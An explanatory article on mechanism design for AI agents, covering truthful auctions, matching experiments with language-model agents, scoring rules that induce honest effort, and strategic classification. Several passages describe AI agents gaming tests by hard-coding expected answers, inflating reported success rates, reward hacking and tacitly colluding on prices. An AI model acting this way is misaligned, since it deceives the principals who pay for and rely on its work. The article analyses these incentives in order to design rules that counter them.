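# Mechanism design for AI agents: inducing effort and truthful reporting of features

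## Hidden effort, hidden features and agents that respond to incentives

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties will bring about a desired result. Economists developed it for auctions, taxes, school places and employment contracts. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Such an agent can game the measure that decides its score or pay instead of doing the work, and it can misreport information about itself.

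### A firm hires a software agent

Suppose a firm needs to replace an old billing program, and several vendors offer software agents that could do it. The firm is the *principal*, the party that sets the rule and wants work done or the right agent chosen. Each vendor, together with its software, is an *agent*, a party that responds to the rule in its own interest. An agent's *type* is what it privately knows about itself, which in this example is how often it succeeds at such tasks and what the computing for each attempt costs. Its *features* are the attributes on which the firm judges it. The firm can observe some of these, such as a test result, but relies on the agent's report for others, such as a list of past projects. A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports or observed results into scores, payments, permissions or selections. Two examples are "the lowest price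 gets the job" and "$100 if the program passes our tests".

Under that last rule, the agent can earn more by cheating. Suppose the firm runs 40 tests. The agent can rewrite the program properly, at a cost of $60 in computing, or for $5 it can write code that recognises the 40 test inputs and returns the expected answers. Either way the tests pass and the firm pays $100, so the agent makes $40 from honest work and $95 from cheating. The principal cannot see how much effort the agent makes, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. The firm has to change what the payment depends on, because raising the fee does not help. Even at $1,000, cheating is still $55 more profitable.

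Misreporting arises before any work starts. If one agent solves 90% of such tasks and another 50%, and the firm hires whichever reports the higher success rate, both have reason to report 99%. The firm may then hire the weaker agent, which is the wrong choice even if that agent works as hard as it can.

A principal often faces both problems at once, because an agent can misstate its ability and then slack on the contract it gets. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, therefore require a mechanism for AI agents to induce both honest reports and obedience in the actions that follow. The two must be checked jointly, since an agent may gain from combining a lie with disobedience even if it would gain from neither alone.

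### Truthful rules and the revelation principle

A mechanism is *truthful*, or incentive-compatible, when no agent gains by misreporting its type. In the strongest version, reporting truthfully is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative no matter what the other agents do. Economists call such a mechanism *strategy-proof*.

For example, suppose a firm holds an auction among three vendors of equal quality, whose costs are $30, $50 and $70. It asks each for a price, hires the lowest bidder and pays it the *second-lowest* price. The $30 vendor's own price determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid. If the best rival price is above $30, asking $30 wins the job at a profit, and asking more only adds a risk of losing it. If the best rival price is below $30, winning would mean working at a loss, and asking $30 avoids that. So the vendor asks $30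 without guessing anything about its rivals, receives $50 and earns $20. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) extends this reasoning to sellers of language-model services that differ in quality. Each seller reports the expected value of its answer minus its cost as a single figure, and reporting it truthfully is again a dominant strategy, whatever the runner-up's score.

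Under many rules, agents have no dominant strategy. If the firm pays the winner its own price, the $30 vendor should ask for more than $30, and how much more depends on what its rivals ask. The usual prediction is then an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose two vendors each know only that the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. In equilibrium, each asks for the price halfway between its own cost and $100, so the $30 vendor asks for $65.

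The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to study the endless variety of rules under which agents don't report truthfully. Under stated conditions, a mechanism in which agents report truthfully can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The proof builds the agent's own strategy into the rule. Here, the firm asks vendors to report their costs and enters a price for each one, halfway between the reported cost and $100. A vendor that truthfully reports $30 gets a price of $65, beats the rival 70% of the time and expects $24.50. Reporting $40 raises the price to $70 but cuts the chance of winning to 60%, for an expected $24. Reporting $20 also yields $24. Every lie under the new rule leads to a price the vendor could have asked under the old one, and none of those prices would have improved on its equilibrium choice.

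A designer can therefore search among truthful mechanisms alone, and a proof that no truthful mechanism reaches some goal holds for all mechanisms. Bergemann and colleagues prove a form of the principle for agents that act as well as report, where the mechanism also recommends an action and the agent must find it best to comply. The principle guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium of the new mechanism, which may have other, worse ones. It also assumes that the principal sticks to the announced rule. The standard form assumes that every type can make every report, and it can fail when some types cannot pass themselves off as others.

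Social choice theory applies when a decision must combine the preferences of many agents, as when the firm asks five software agents to vote on which of them should lead the project. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reviews the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that no reasonable voting rule over three or more alternatives is strategy-proof in general, unless it makes one voter a dictator. A voter whose favourite has no chance, for example, may do better by backing its second choice. The auction above avoids this problem because preferences there have a simple form, with each vendor caring only about its own profit. Agents that vote on one another also have a stake in their own selection, so impartial rules never let an agent's vote affect its own chances.

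### What it means for an AI agent to have preferences

All of this assumes that agents have preferences. A vendor wants its fee, but it is less clear whether its software has preferences, or what they would be. Bergemann and colleagues offer a literal and an as-if reading of this assumption.

Taken literally, an AI system's preferences are the rewards that training has built in. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Nobody can observe the resulting preferences directly, because a language model first learns to predict text and then goes through several more rounds of training, which produce an opaque mixture. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat the agent's preferences as unknown to the principal, much as an auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to a bidder.

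On the as-if reading, a system whose choices are coherent can be described as if it were maximising some quantity, whatever goes on inside it. If it picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, no such description fits. In support of this reading, Bergemann and colleagues cite findings that GPT models often pass standard consistency tests when they allocate a budget, and that choices between pairs of options become more consistent as models grow. They add that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so any result holds for a given set of instructions. A model told to "maximise the vendor's profit" may count as a different type from the same model told to "do careful work".

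The as-if reading is enough for mechanism design, whose theorems use only agents' choices, and it can be tested. Early tests were discouraging. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models with multiple-choice questions on economic decisions. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did well on simple questions but did no better than guessing on "best response", which means choosing the best action when the opponent's action is known. The theory is of little use for an agent that cannot do this.

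### Do language-model agents follow the incentives?

Two years later, the evidence had changed a good deal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In its small simulated markets, five applicants, each played by a language model, sought places at five institutions that could take one applicant each. Every applicant received a true preference list and then submitted a ranking, which didn't have to match it. Applicants also knew everyone else's preferences, which makes profitable lying as easy as possible. Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for every combination of model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), matching rule, preference pattern and cover story.

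They compared five rules:

- *Deferred acceptance*: applicants apply down their lists, and each institution provisionally holds its best applicant so far. Nothing is final until the end, so trying for a first choice costs nothing.
- *Random serial dictatorship*: applicants choose in an order set by lottery.
- *Top trading cycles*: applicants in effect swap the priorities they hold at different institutions.
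- *The Boston rule*: each acceptance is final at once, so an applicant who wastes its first choice on a popular institution may find the second already full.
- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*: the procedure reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that displaced others without helping the applicant. This improves the matches but leaves some openings for profitable lying.

The table gives the share of applicants who submitted their true ranking, as reported by Hoshino and colleagues, next to the results they collect from experiments with people.

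| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | No | far below the other four | widespread misreporting |

The figures for the two deferred-acceptance rules are averages over the two preference patterns in which lying can help a participant under the adjusted version. They can be compared fairly closely with the figures for people. The comparison for the lottery rule is rougher because the instructions differed between the studies.

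High rates of honesty alone would be weak evidence that the models respond to incentives, since a model might report truthfully out of habit. The Boston results are stronger evidence, because the models misreported often, and those that did frequently got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. The models also told the truth more often under plain deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, as the theory predicts, whereas people did the opposite. But the models' response to incentives was far from perfect. Under the adjusted rule many lies left the liar worse off, and under top trading cycles Gemini often misreported when it had nothing to gain. Both procedures are complicated, and Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misread the rules or overthought their strategy.

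There are two further reasons for caution. First, some models named the mechanism or mentioned its dominant strategy, although the prompt did neither. Some of the honesty may therefore come from textbook knowledge, which would not help with a rule that nobody has written about. Second, the paper's sample prompt for deferred acceptance includes the extra stage of the adjusted rule. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because identical prompts should not have produced such different rates, but it leaves some doubt about which prompt the models were given.

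Truth-telling was also lower when the same market was described as a job market than when described as high-school admissions or the allocation of nursery places, mainly because of GPT-5.2. The experiment cannot show whether more reasoning would help, because GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none" throughout. Hoshino and colleagues mention reasoning resources only as a factor that may matter.

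*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) varied the prompt more systematically, using older models chosen because they still made mistakes. Under deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding a short note that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced this to 0.2%. Prompts to plan ahead through the rounds, or to think about what the other applicants believed, made play worse overall. In second-price auctions, the most common stated plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays its own bid, but here the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding lower does not reduce the price. Stronger models were already close to truthful, so such prompts could do little to improve their play.

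Models can still differ greatly. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of a truthful auction with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were close and the right bidder always won. A principal that relies on a truthful rule would do well to test it on the model it plans to deploy.

Agents that respond to incentives do not always help the principal. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added payments, penalties, contracts, messages or a mediator to 1,535 games played by six models. On average, each device led to more choices that were best for the players jointly. The exception was Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and each would like the other to swerve. Contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%, because models that expected the other driver to swerve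 often went straight. Going straight is the best response to a driver who will swerve, so the models were responding to incentives as the theory assumes, even though the result got worse. Similarly, the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language-model agents end up setting prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, as simpler learning algorithms had done before.

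## A scoring rule for one agent that can work or cheat

Paying a fixed fee when a program passes its tests rewards cheating. A firm could instead score the program on several features, such as test results, speed and a reviewer's rating, and choose how much each one counts. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when some score of this kind makes honest work the agent's best response. They had students, job applicants and restaurants in mind, and later researchers applied the model to language models.

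### Effort, features and scores

The agent in the model has a fixed budget of effort, say ten hours, and divides it among several actions. This division is its *effort profile*. The principal sees only features, and each action feeds each feature at a fixed rate. The rates form a matrix with one row per action and one column per feature. If the agent spends x_j hours on action j, and each hour contributes α_ji to feature i, then the value of the feature is

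F_i = f_i(α_1i·x_1 + α_2i·x_2 + … + α_mi·x_m).

The function f_i always rises, but its slope may decrease, since raising a test score from 90% to 100% can take more study than raising it from 50% to 60%.

A mechanism turns the features into a score, which the agent tries to maximize. Under a *monotone* mechanism, better features never lower the score, and there is always at least one feature whose improvement raises it, so the agent always has a use for spare effort. A *linear* mechanism adds up the features with fixed non-negative weights. A mechanism *induces* an effort profile if that profile is among the agent's best responses, even if other profiles score equally well.

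Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a classroom. A teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose that an hour of each adds these points:

| One hour of | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Studying is the slower way to raise either score, so the student will cheat if the teacher counts only the test. If the teacher adds the two scores together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies for all ten hours. If scores rise at a constant rate with the hours spent, studying does at least as well as cheating or copying whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

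Now suppose that studying adds only 1 point an hour to each score. The student can get the same result as an hour of study from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, which leaves 20 minutes to raise the scores further. With equal weights, studying earns 2 points an hour, while cheating or copying earns 3. Shifting weight towards the test makes cheating more attractive, and shifting it towards homework makes copying more attractive. More elaborate rules fail too. If the teacher adds a bonus equal to the lower of the two scores, ten hours of study earn 30 points, while five hours of cheating and five of copying earn 45.

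The break-even point is 1.5 points per score. Below it, the teacher has to change the rates themselves. For example, if random audits cancelled half the gains from cheating and copying, cheating and copying would each add 1.5 points on average, and with equal weights students would again do best by studying.

### Why a weighted sum is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to inducing an action. Their test finds the least effort, divided among actions in any way, that produces at least as much of every feature as one hour of the action in question. This is never more than an hour, because the agent can always use the action itself. If it is less than an hour, no monotone mechanism induces the action, because the agent could switch to the substitute without lowering its score and spend the time saved on raising the score further. If it is exactly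 an hour, some linear mechanism induces the action.

The proof finds the weights using duality, the standard fact that each minimisation problem of this kind has a companion problem with the same answer. Here, the companion problem is to assign a value to each feature so that no action is worth more than 1 per hour and the desired action is worth as much as possible. In the original classroom, a value of ¼ per point makes an hour of studying worth 1 and an hour of cheating worth ¾, so these values can serve as the grading weights. When studying adds only 1 point to each score, neither value can exceed ⅓, or an hour of cheating or copying would be worth more than 1. An hour of studying is then worth at most ⅔, which matches the 40 minutes of cheating and copying that replace it.

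The same reasoning covers profiles that combine several actions. If any monotone mechanism induces a profile, a linear one does too, so a principal who finds that no set of weights works need not try more complex monotone mechanisms. Whether a profile is inducible depends only on which actions it uses, not on their proportions. If a monotone mechanism induces one mix of reading and practice problems, then for any other mix of the two, or for either activity alone, there is a linear mechanism that induces it.

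The size of the budget and the flattening of scores can affect the weights, but they don't affect whether a suitable rule exists. If the test score has flattened until it rises half as fast as the homework score, the teacher can compensate by doubling the weight on the test.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and that the principal knows the conversion rates. It also covers only one agent, or a group with identical rates. Designing one rule for several kinds of agent is harder.

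### When the principal wants a mix of work

It is easy to check whether a given profile is inducible, but finding the best inducible profile can be very hard. Suppose a language teacher wants pupils to practise both speaking and writing. An hour of speaking practice adds 3 points to the oral exam, an hour of writing practice adds 3 to the written exam, and an hour of memorising stock phrases adds 2 to both. The numbers are the same as in the classroom example, but the action that raises both scores is now the one the teacher doesn't want. If only the oral exam counts, pupils practise speaking, and if only the written exam counts, they practise writing. No rule gets them to do both, because an hour split equally between speaking and writing adds 1.5 points to each exam, and memorising does the same in 45 minutes.

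With many useful activities, only some pairs will have such a shortcut. A teacher who wants pupils to do as many of the activities as possible must then find the largest group in which no pair has one. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm for it stays fast on every instance as the number of activities grows. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this link to prove that optimising over inducible profiles is hard in general, even for simple objectives. Ten activities have 1,023 combinations, so checking them all is feasible, but fifty have more than a quadrillion. The difficulty disappears if one rule can induce all the useful activities together, because every mix of them is then available.

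The average of two acceptable rules can also be unacceptable. If either kind of practice is acceptable, the language teacher can grade only the oral exam or only the written one. But averaging these two rules gives the exams equal weight, and pupils respond by memorising phrases. Many methods for fitting weights to data assume that the average of two acceptable rules is also acceptable, so they lose their guarantees here. This problem does not arise when there is a single target action. The classroom teacher can pick any test weight between one third and two thirds, including the one that best predicts how students do later.

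### Language models as the agent

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) applies the model to a designer who prompts a language model. The prompt serves as the scoring rule, and the computing power that the language model may use on its answer is the effort budget. The designer can steer only by broad features. For example, a prompt might ask for references on a general subject when the designer wants a precise balance of narrower topics. As in the original model, a larger budget scales up the output but does not change the set of obtainable mixtures.

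Running several copies of the model under different prompts can help. In the language class example, one copy could face only the oral exam and another only the written exam. Together they would do both kinds of practice, which no single rule can induce. Combining outputs can also produce a result that no single copy could produce, or move the result away from a limit that each copy runs into alone. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs helps only if it does at least one of these things. They also constructed an example of each in a toy task where GPT models compiled lists of references. These examples show that the effects can occur in real models, but not how much they matter in practice.

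Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a gloomier conclusion about *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the principal wanted. In their model, the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and the agent cares partly about its score and partly about the principal's real goals. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them and rewards it at its true value, and the agent weighs the score and the real goals equally. If quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension, when 50% would be best.

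Wang and Huang argue that this distortion is unavoidable and gets worse as agents receive more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with 10 tools to 190 with 20. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters.

But that result assumes that every dimension of quality needs its own separate effort. This assumption fails in the classroom, where studying produces learning and also raises both grades, so students learn even though the teacher never observes learning. An evaluation can induce work on a quality it doesn't measure, provided that nothing else raises the measured features with less effort. A firm that hires a coding agent therefore has reason to look for several checks that sound code passes together and that each need a different trick to fake.

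### Strategic classification

Much of the earlier computer science research, on *strategic classification*, instead studied how to make accurate decisions about people who alter their features to get a better result. Suppose a bank approves loans at a credit score of 600, and customers can easily gain up to 50 points by opening credit cards they don't need. The extra cards don't make them more likely to repay. If everyone near the threshold does this, the bank can restore its accuracy by raising the threshold to 650, but then a reliable customer with a score of 620 has to open the cards too. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, note that classifiers designed without distinguishing gaming from improvement can be too conservative and burden society.

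*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes models at the opposite extreme, where every change is a real improvement. For example, a borrower who pays off old debt raises their score and becomes more creditworthy. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for both gaming and real improvement, and their principal wants to encourage improvement. A rule that nobody could influence would end gaming but also remove the incentive to study.

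A rule chosen for accuracy can make behaviour worse. In the model in *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025), people decide whether to comply with a requirement, and a classifier then rewards or punishes them based on a noisy signal. In one example, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The most accurate rule that rewards high signals raises compliance to 91% and classifies 85% of people correctly. A rule that rewards only very low signals cuts compliance to 7% but classifies 87% correctly. It makes few mistakes because almost nobody complies and almost nobody gets the reward. A designer who cared only about accuracy would pick the second rule. Penn and Patty prove that this cannot happen if the designer prefers compliance whatever the classifier decides, under one further mild condition.

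They also let people cheat, which improves the signal and takes less effort than complying. The most accurate rule may then reward only a middle band of signals, or only signals outside that band. Such a rule is not monotone, so Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not cover it. The theorem also assumes that the score can take many values, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules are best when the outcome is yes or no.

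### Telling improvement from gaming

In a classroom, it is clear that studying is work and copying is not. In other settings, the principal may not know which actions improve the quality it cares about. Miller and colleagues argue that this is the main difficulty in designing incentives. They define improvement as a response that raises the true quality, and gaming as one that changes only the prediction.

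The paper's example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, rewarding it makes applicants better engineers. But if contributing only reflects the skill engineers already have, rewarding it produces more contributions without improving skill. Records of past applicants can look the same in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They consider a general procedure for designing incentives, which takes past data and the cost of changing each feature, and either finds a rule that induces improvement or reports that none exists. A researcher could use this procedure to discover causes. If contributions and skill are directly linked but the direction is unknown, the researcher sets the cost of changing contributions to zero and all other costs prohibitively high. Contributions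 cause skill if the procedure finds a rule, and skill causes contributions if it reports that none exists. One such query settles the direction of each link, as long as it is always possible to improve an effect by changing its cause. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect, which generally can't be done from past data alone.

Miller and colleagues stress that good incentives are still possible, because the principal can get the causal knowledge it needs by experiment. They point to follow-up work in which Shavit and colleagues (2020) use agents' responses to a rule as causal evidence, and Bechavod and colleagues (2020) prove that such responses can help reveal causes. The company could reward open-source work in one hiring round and then check whether applicants' skills had improved.

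A feature can be worth keeping even if it does not itself cause quality. For example, grading students on test scores can lead them to learn, even though the scores do not cause learning. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier uses only a non-causal feature and still induces improvement, because changing the feature together with its underlying cause is easier than changing the feature alone.

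### Agents that are unsure of the rule

The agent also needs to know a good deal. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, study an agent that must reach a passing score but has only a rough idea of the weights, or of how one feature affects another. It looks for the cheapest effort that will pass with a high probability, such as 95%. In one tractable case, the effort it puts into a feature is proportional to

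m / (a + b·v),

where m is the feature's expected contribution to the score, v is the variance of that contribution, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the problem. Take a and b to be 1. A desirable feature with an expected contribution of 1.2 and a variance of 1 gets 0.6 units of effort. An undesirable feature with an expected contribution of 1 and a variance of 0.25 gets 0.8. If the agent knew both contributions exactly, the desirable feature would get more.

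Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of heart-disease risk, using causal links from a survey of medical experts. The doctor's rule uses only clinical measures (diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity). Patients can treat these directly or change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking, which the doctor would prefer but cannot observe. The simulated patients put a lot of effort into their habits even though the rule gives these no weight, because better habits improve the clinical measures. As patients become less sure of the weights, they shift towards direct treatment. A habit affects several measures, so uncertainty about each measure's weight makes the habit's benefit less predictable.

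Uncertainty can also favour the desirable action. In the classroom example where studying adds 2 points to each score, a student who knows only that the two weights add up to 1 will earn 2 points an hour by studying, whatever the weights are, but anything from 0 to 3 by cheating on the test. This gives a cautious student more reason to study. Efthymiou and colleagues likewise find that uncertainty about undesirable features helps the principal. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on whether work or gaming has the less predictable payoff. Deliberately keeping the rule secret is still risky because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, details tend to leak and insiders then gain an advantage over outsiders.

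### More than one round

Repeated grading can make studying worthwhile in the classroom where it adds only 1 point to each score and cheating adds 3 to one. In *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021), knowledge carries over from one round of grading to the next, but the gains from cheating do not. Suppose there are three rounds and each score makes up half of the grade. An hour of studying in the first round raises both scores by 1 point in every round, which adds 3 points to the student's total grade across the rounds. An hour of cheating raises one score by 3 points once, which adds only 1.5. In the second round, studying adds 2 points to the total, still more than cheating. In the last round, it adds only 1 because there are no later rounds to benefit, so the student cheats, as in a course with a single round.

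If only a tenth of what the student learns carries over, an hour of studying takes five more rounds to break even. Harris and colleagues show that as long as some knowledge lasts, a long enough course gives the student a reason to study. Linear rules are still enough, although the best weights may change from round to round.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a simple condition for a related model, in which agents win promotion or suffer relegation between levels. In a single round, no classifier can induce improvement if it costs more than gaming. Over many rounds, improvement is out of reach only if

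(1 − patience × retention) × cost of improvement > cost of gaming.

Patience measures how much the agent values the future, and retention is the share of an improvement that lasts. Both are below 1. Suppose improvement costs 3 and gaming costs 2, which rules out improvement in a single round. With patience of 0.9 and retention of 0.8, the effective cost of improvement falls to 0.84, and a suitable classifier may be able to induce it. If both are 0.5, the effective cost is 2.25, still above the cost of gaming, and no classifier can induce improvement.

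Both models work only if the agent keeps what it gains and cares about later scores. A contractor hired for a single job has no later scores, and a software agent that starts every job with an empty memory keeps nothing from the last one.

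## One scoring rule for several kinds of agent

In most groups, agents turn effort into results at different rates, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem does not cover this case. One student learns best alone and another with friends, and a shortcut that works for one vendor's software may be useless to another's. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to such groups, with course grades as the main example. Each agent has its own conversion rates and one unit of effort. The principal announces a single scoring rule and wants all agents, or as many as possible, to choose only *admissible* actions, such as studying. An indifferent agent picks the admissible option.

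### Why not a separate rule for each agent?

If each agent had a separate rule, the problem would split into single-agent problems that Kleinberg and Raghavan have already solved. Standard contract theory gives each agent a personal contract, but Alon and colleagues require a common rule for fairness. They list settings where they think only a common rule is realistic, including credit scoring, teaching, the army and jobs under a collective agreement.

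*Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal personal contracts can be. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time if they work and never if they don't. Effort costs the first agent 0.1 and the second 0.01, and the principal earns 1 from each success. The cheapest personal contracts that get both agents to work pay the first 0.2 per success and the second 0.02, so the first gets ten times as much for the same result. The principal keeps 0.89 on average. If the principal instead pays 0.2 for every success, regardless of which agent achieves it, both agents still work and the principal keeps 0.80 on average.

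The loss can be much larger when success probabilities differ widely. Brüstle and colleagues compare what the principal keeps with the total surplus, which is the value of the successes minus the cost of effort. If payments can't be negative, in some cases the surplus is many times the most the principal can keep under a common rule. That multiple grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the highest success probability to the lowest, up to a limit set by the number of agents. A flat payment per success nearly matches the best possible guarantee. It also has only one equilibrium, whereas one that varies with the number of successes can have several, some of them far worse for the principal.

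The same fee is worth less to an agent with higher costs, so agents may feel unequally treated even when their pay is equal. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, instead require that no agent would prefer another's contract to its own. This can be very expensive. Suppose a firm must assign a task worth $100. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of $45, so it needs $50 per success, which leaves the firm $45 on average. Agent B succeeds 1% of the time at a cost of 10 cents. A only breaks even on its contract, but B would expect to make 40 cents from it and so envies A. The firm can avoid envy only by giving B the task for at least $10 per success, which leaves the firm at most 90 cents on average. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the firm's loss has no upper limit, even with one task and two agents, but that it does have a limit if a little envy is tolerated.

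Unlike a principal who pays agents, a teacher spends nothing by giving a high grade. In their model, Alon and colleagues therefore ask only whether a common rule can get everyone to work.

### Two students and one grading scheme

Suppose two students can each study or cheat. The table shows each student's test and homework scores if they spend all their effort on one action, where p is between 1 and 8.

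| All effort on | Student 1 (test, homework) | Student 2 (test, homework) |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 4, p | p, 4 |
| Cheating | 0, 9 | 9, 0 |

A teacher can easily motivate either student separately. Student 1 can cheat only on homework, so the teacher can grade that student on just the test, and student 2 on just the homework. It is harder to motivate both students with the same rule.

If p is 6, equal weights work, because studying earns each student 10 points in total and cheating earns 9.

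If p is 4, no linear rule works. Student 1 studies only if the test weight is at least 1.25 times the homework weight, and student 2 studies only if the homework weight is at least 1.25 times the test weight. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero. The teacher can instead make the grade the lower of the two scores. A student who only studies then gets 4. Any time spent cheating brings one score below 4, which lowers the grade even if the other score rises.

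If p is 1, no monotone rule works. Student 1 gets (4, 1) by studying and (2, 5) by dividing effort equally between studying and cheating. To make student 1 study, the rule must score (4, 1) at least as high as (2, 5). Because the rule is monotone, it must also score (2, 5) higher than (1, 4), which is worse on both features. So (4, 1) must score higher than (1, 4). But student 2 gets (1, 4) by studying, so by the same argument (1, 4) must score higher than (4, 1), which is a contradiction.

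The same inequalities imply that a linear rule works exactly when p is at least 5, and the lower-score rule works exactly when p is at least 4. No monotone rule works when p is below 4.

Unlike in the single-agent case, a nonlinear rule can succeed here where all linear rules fail. This is because it can require a good result on both features, while a linear rule always lets a student offset a low score on one with a high score on the other.

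The advantage can be as large as the number of agents. In another example from Alon and colleagues, here with three agents and three features, each agent has one admissible action and two tricks:

| Agent | Honest work | Tricks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 on feature 1 | 5 on feature 2, or 5 on feature 3 |
| B | 2 on feature 2 | 1 on feature 1, or 5 on feature 3 |
| C | 2 on feature 3 | 1 on feature 1, or 1 on feature 2 |

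No linear rule gets more than one of them to work honestly. A does so only if the weight on feature 1 is at least 2.5 times the weight on feature 2, but B does so only if it is at most twice that weight. The other pairs conflict in the same way. A nonlinear rule can get all three to work honestly by giving 3 points for reaching 2 on feature 1, otherwise 2 points for reaching 2 on feature 2, and otherwise 1 point for reaching 2 on feature 3. B can't reach 2 on feature 1, and C can't reach 2 on feature 1 or feature 2, so each agent earns the most points it can by working honestly. The same construction works for any number of agents, and a different one does the same with only two features.

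### Which agents can imitate which

When p is 1, the teacher fails because each student can fake the other's honest result. Alon and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. They choose an admissible profile for each agent, and the features it produces are that agent's honest result. Agent A can *imitate* agent B if A has an inadmissible profile that does at least as well as B's honest result on every feature. The imitation is *strict* if A can do better on every feature. The *imitation graph* has a point for each agent and an arrow from A to B whenever A can imitate B. An agent has an arrow to itself if it can match its own honest result by gaming.

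According to the theorem, a monotone rule can get all agents to choose admissible actions exactly when some choice of admissible profiles gives an imitation graph with no cycle that contains a strict arrow.

One half of the proof assumes that a rule works and compares the scores of the honest results that agents choose under it. If A can imitate B, A's honest score must be at least as high as B's, or A would do better by imitating B. If the imitation is strict, A's score must be higher than B's. In a cycle with a strict arrow, an agent's score would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. The case of p = 1 is a cycle of two strict arrows.

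For the other half, suppose there is no such cycle. The principal can then rank the agents so that an imitator never ranks below an agent it can imitate. Agents that can imitate one another around a cycle share a rank. The rule compares an agent's features with all the honest results and finds those that they match or beat on every feature. The score is

the highest value of: rank + (smallest margin on any feature) / B,

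taken over those honest results. The constant B is large enough to keep the second term below 1. This small bonus gives agents a use for spare effort, as a monotone rule must.

Now suppose agent A could raise its score by gaming. Its faked features would have to match or beat the honest result of some agent C that ranks at least as high as A. But then A can imitate C, so A also ranks at least as high as C, and the two must share a rank. The gain can therefore come only from the bonus, so A must beat C's honest result on every feature, which makes the arrow from A to C strict. Since they share a rank, either C is A itself or a chain of arrows leads back from C to A. Both cases give a cycle with a strict arrow, which contradicts the assumption.

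The three-agent rule above illustrates this ranking. A can imitate B and C, and B can imitate C, so A receives 3 points, B receives 2 and C receives 1. All three face the same rule and do honest work, but A scores highest because it has the best opportunities to cheat, and a lower score would give it a reason to use them. A principal that also wants scores to show who is most capable may find such a rule unacceptable.

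### How hard it is to find a rule

Alon and colleagues then ask how quickly a computer can find a suitable rule. They distinguish eight problems, according to whether the rule can be any monotone one or must be linear, whether it must work for all agents or as many as possible, and whether the principal wants one given profile or accepts any mix of admissible actions. In the table, "polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial algorithm is known for *NP-complete* problems.

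| Goal | Any monotone rule | Linear rules only |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, one given profile | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| All agents, any admissible actions | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of features | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of features |
| As many agents as possible, one given profile | NP-complete, even with two features | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of features |
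| As many agents as possible, any admissible actions | NP-complete, even with two features | NP-complete, but polynomial for a fixed number of features |

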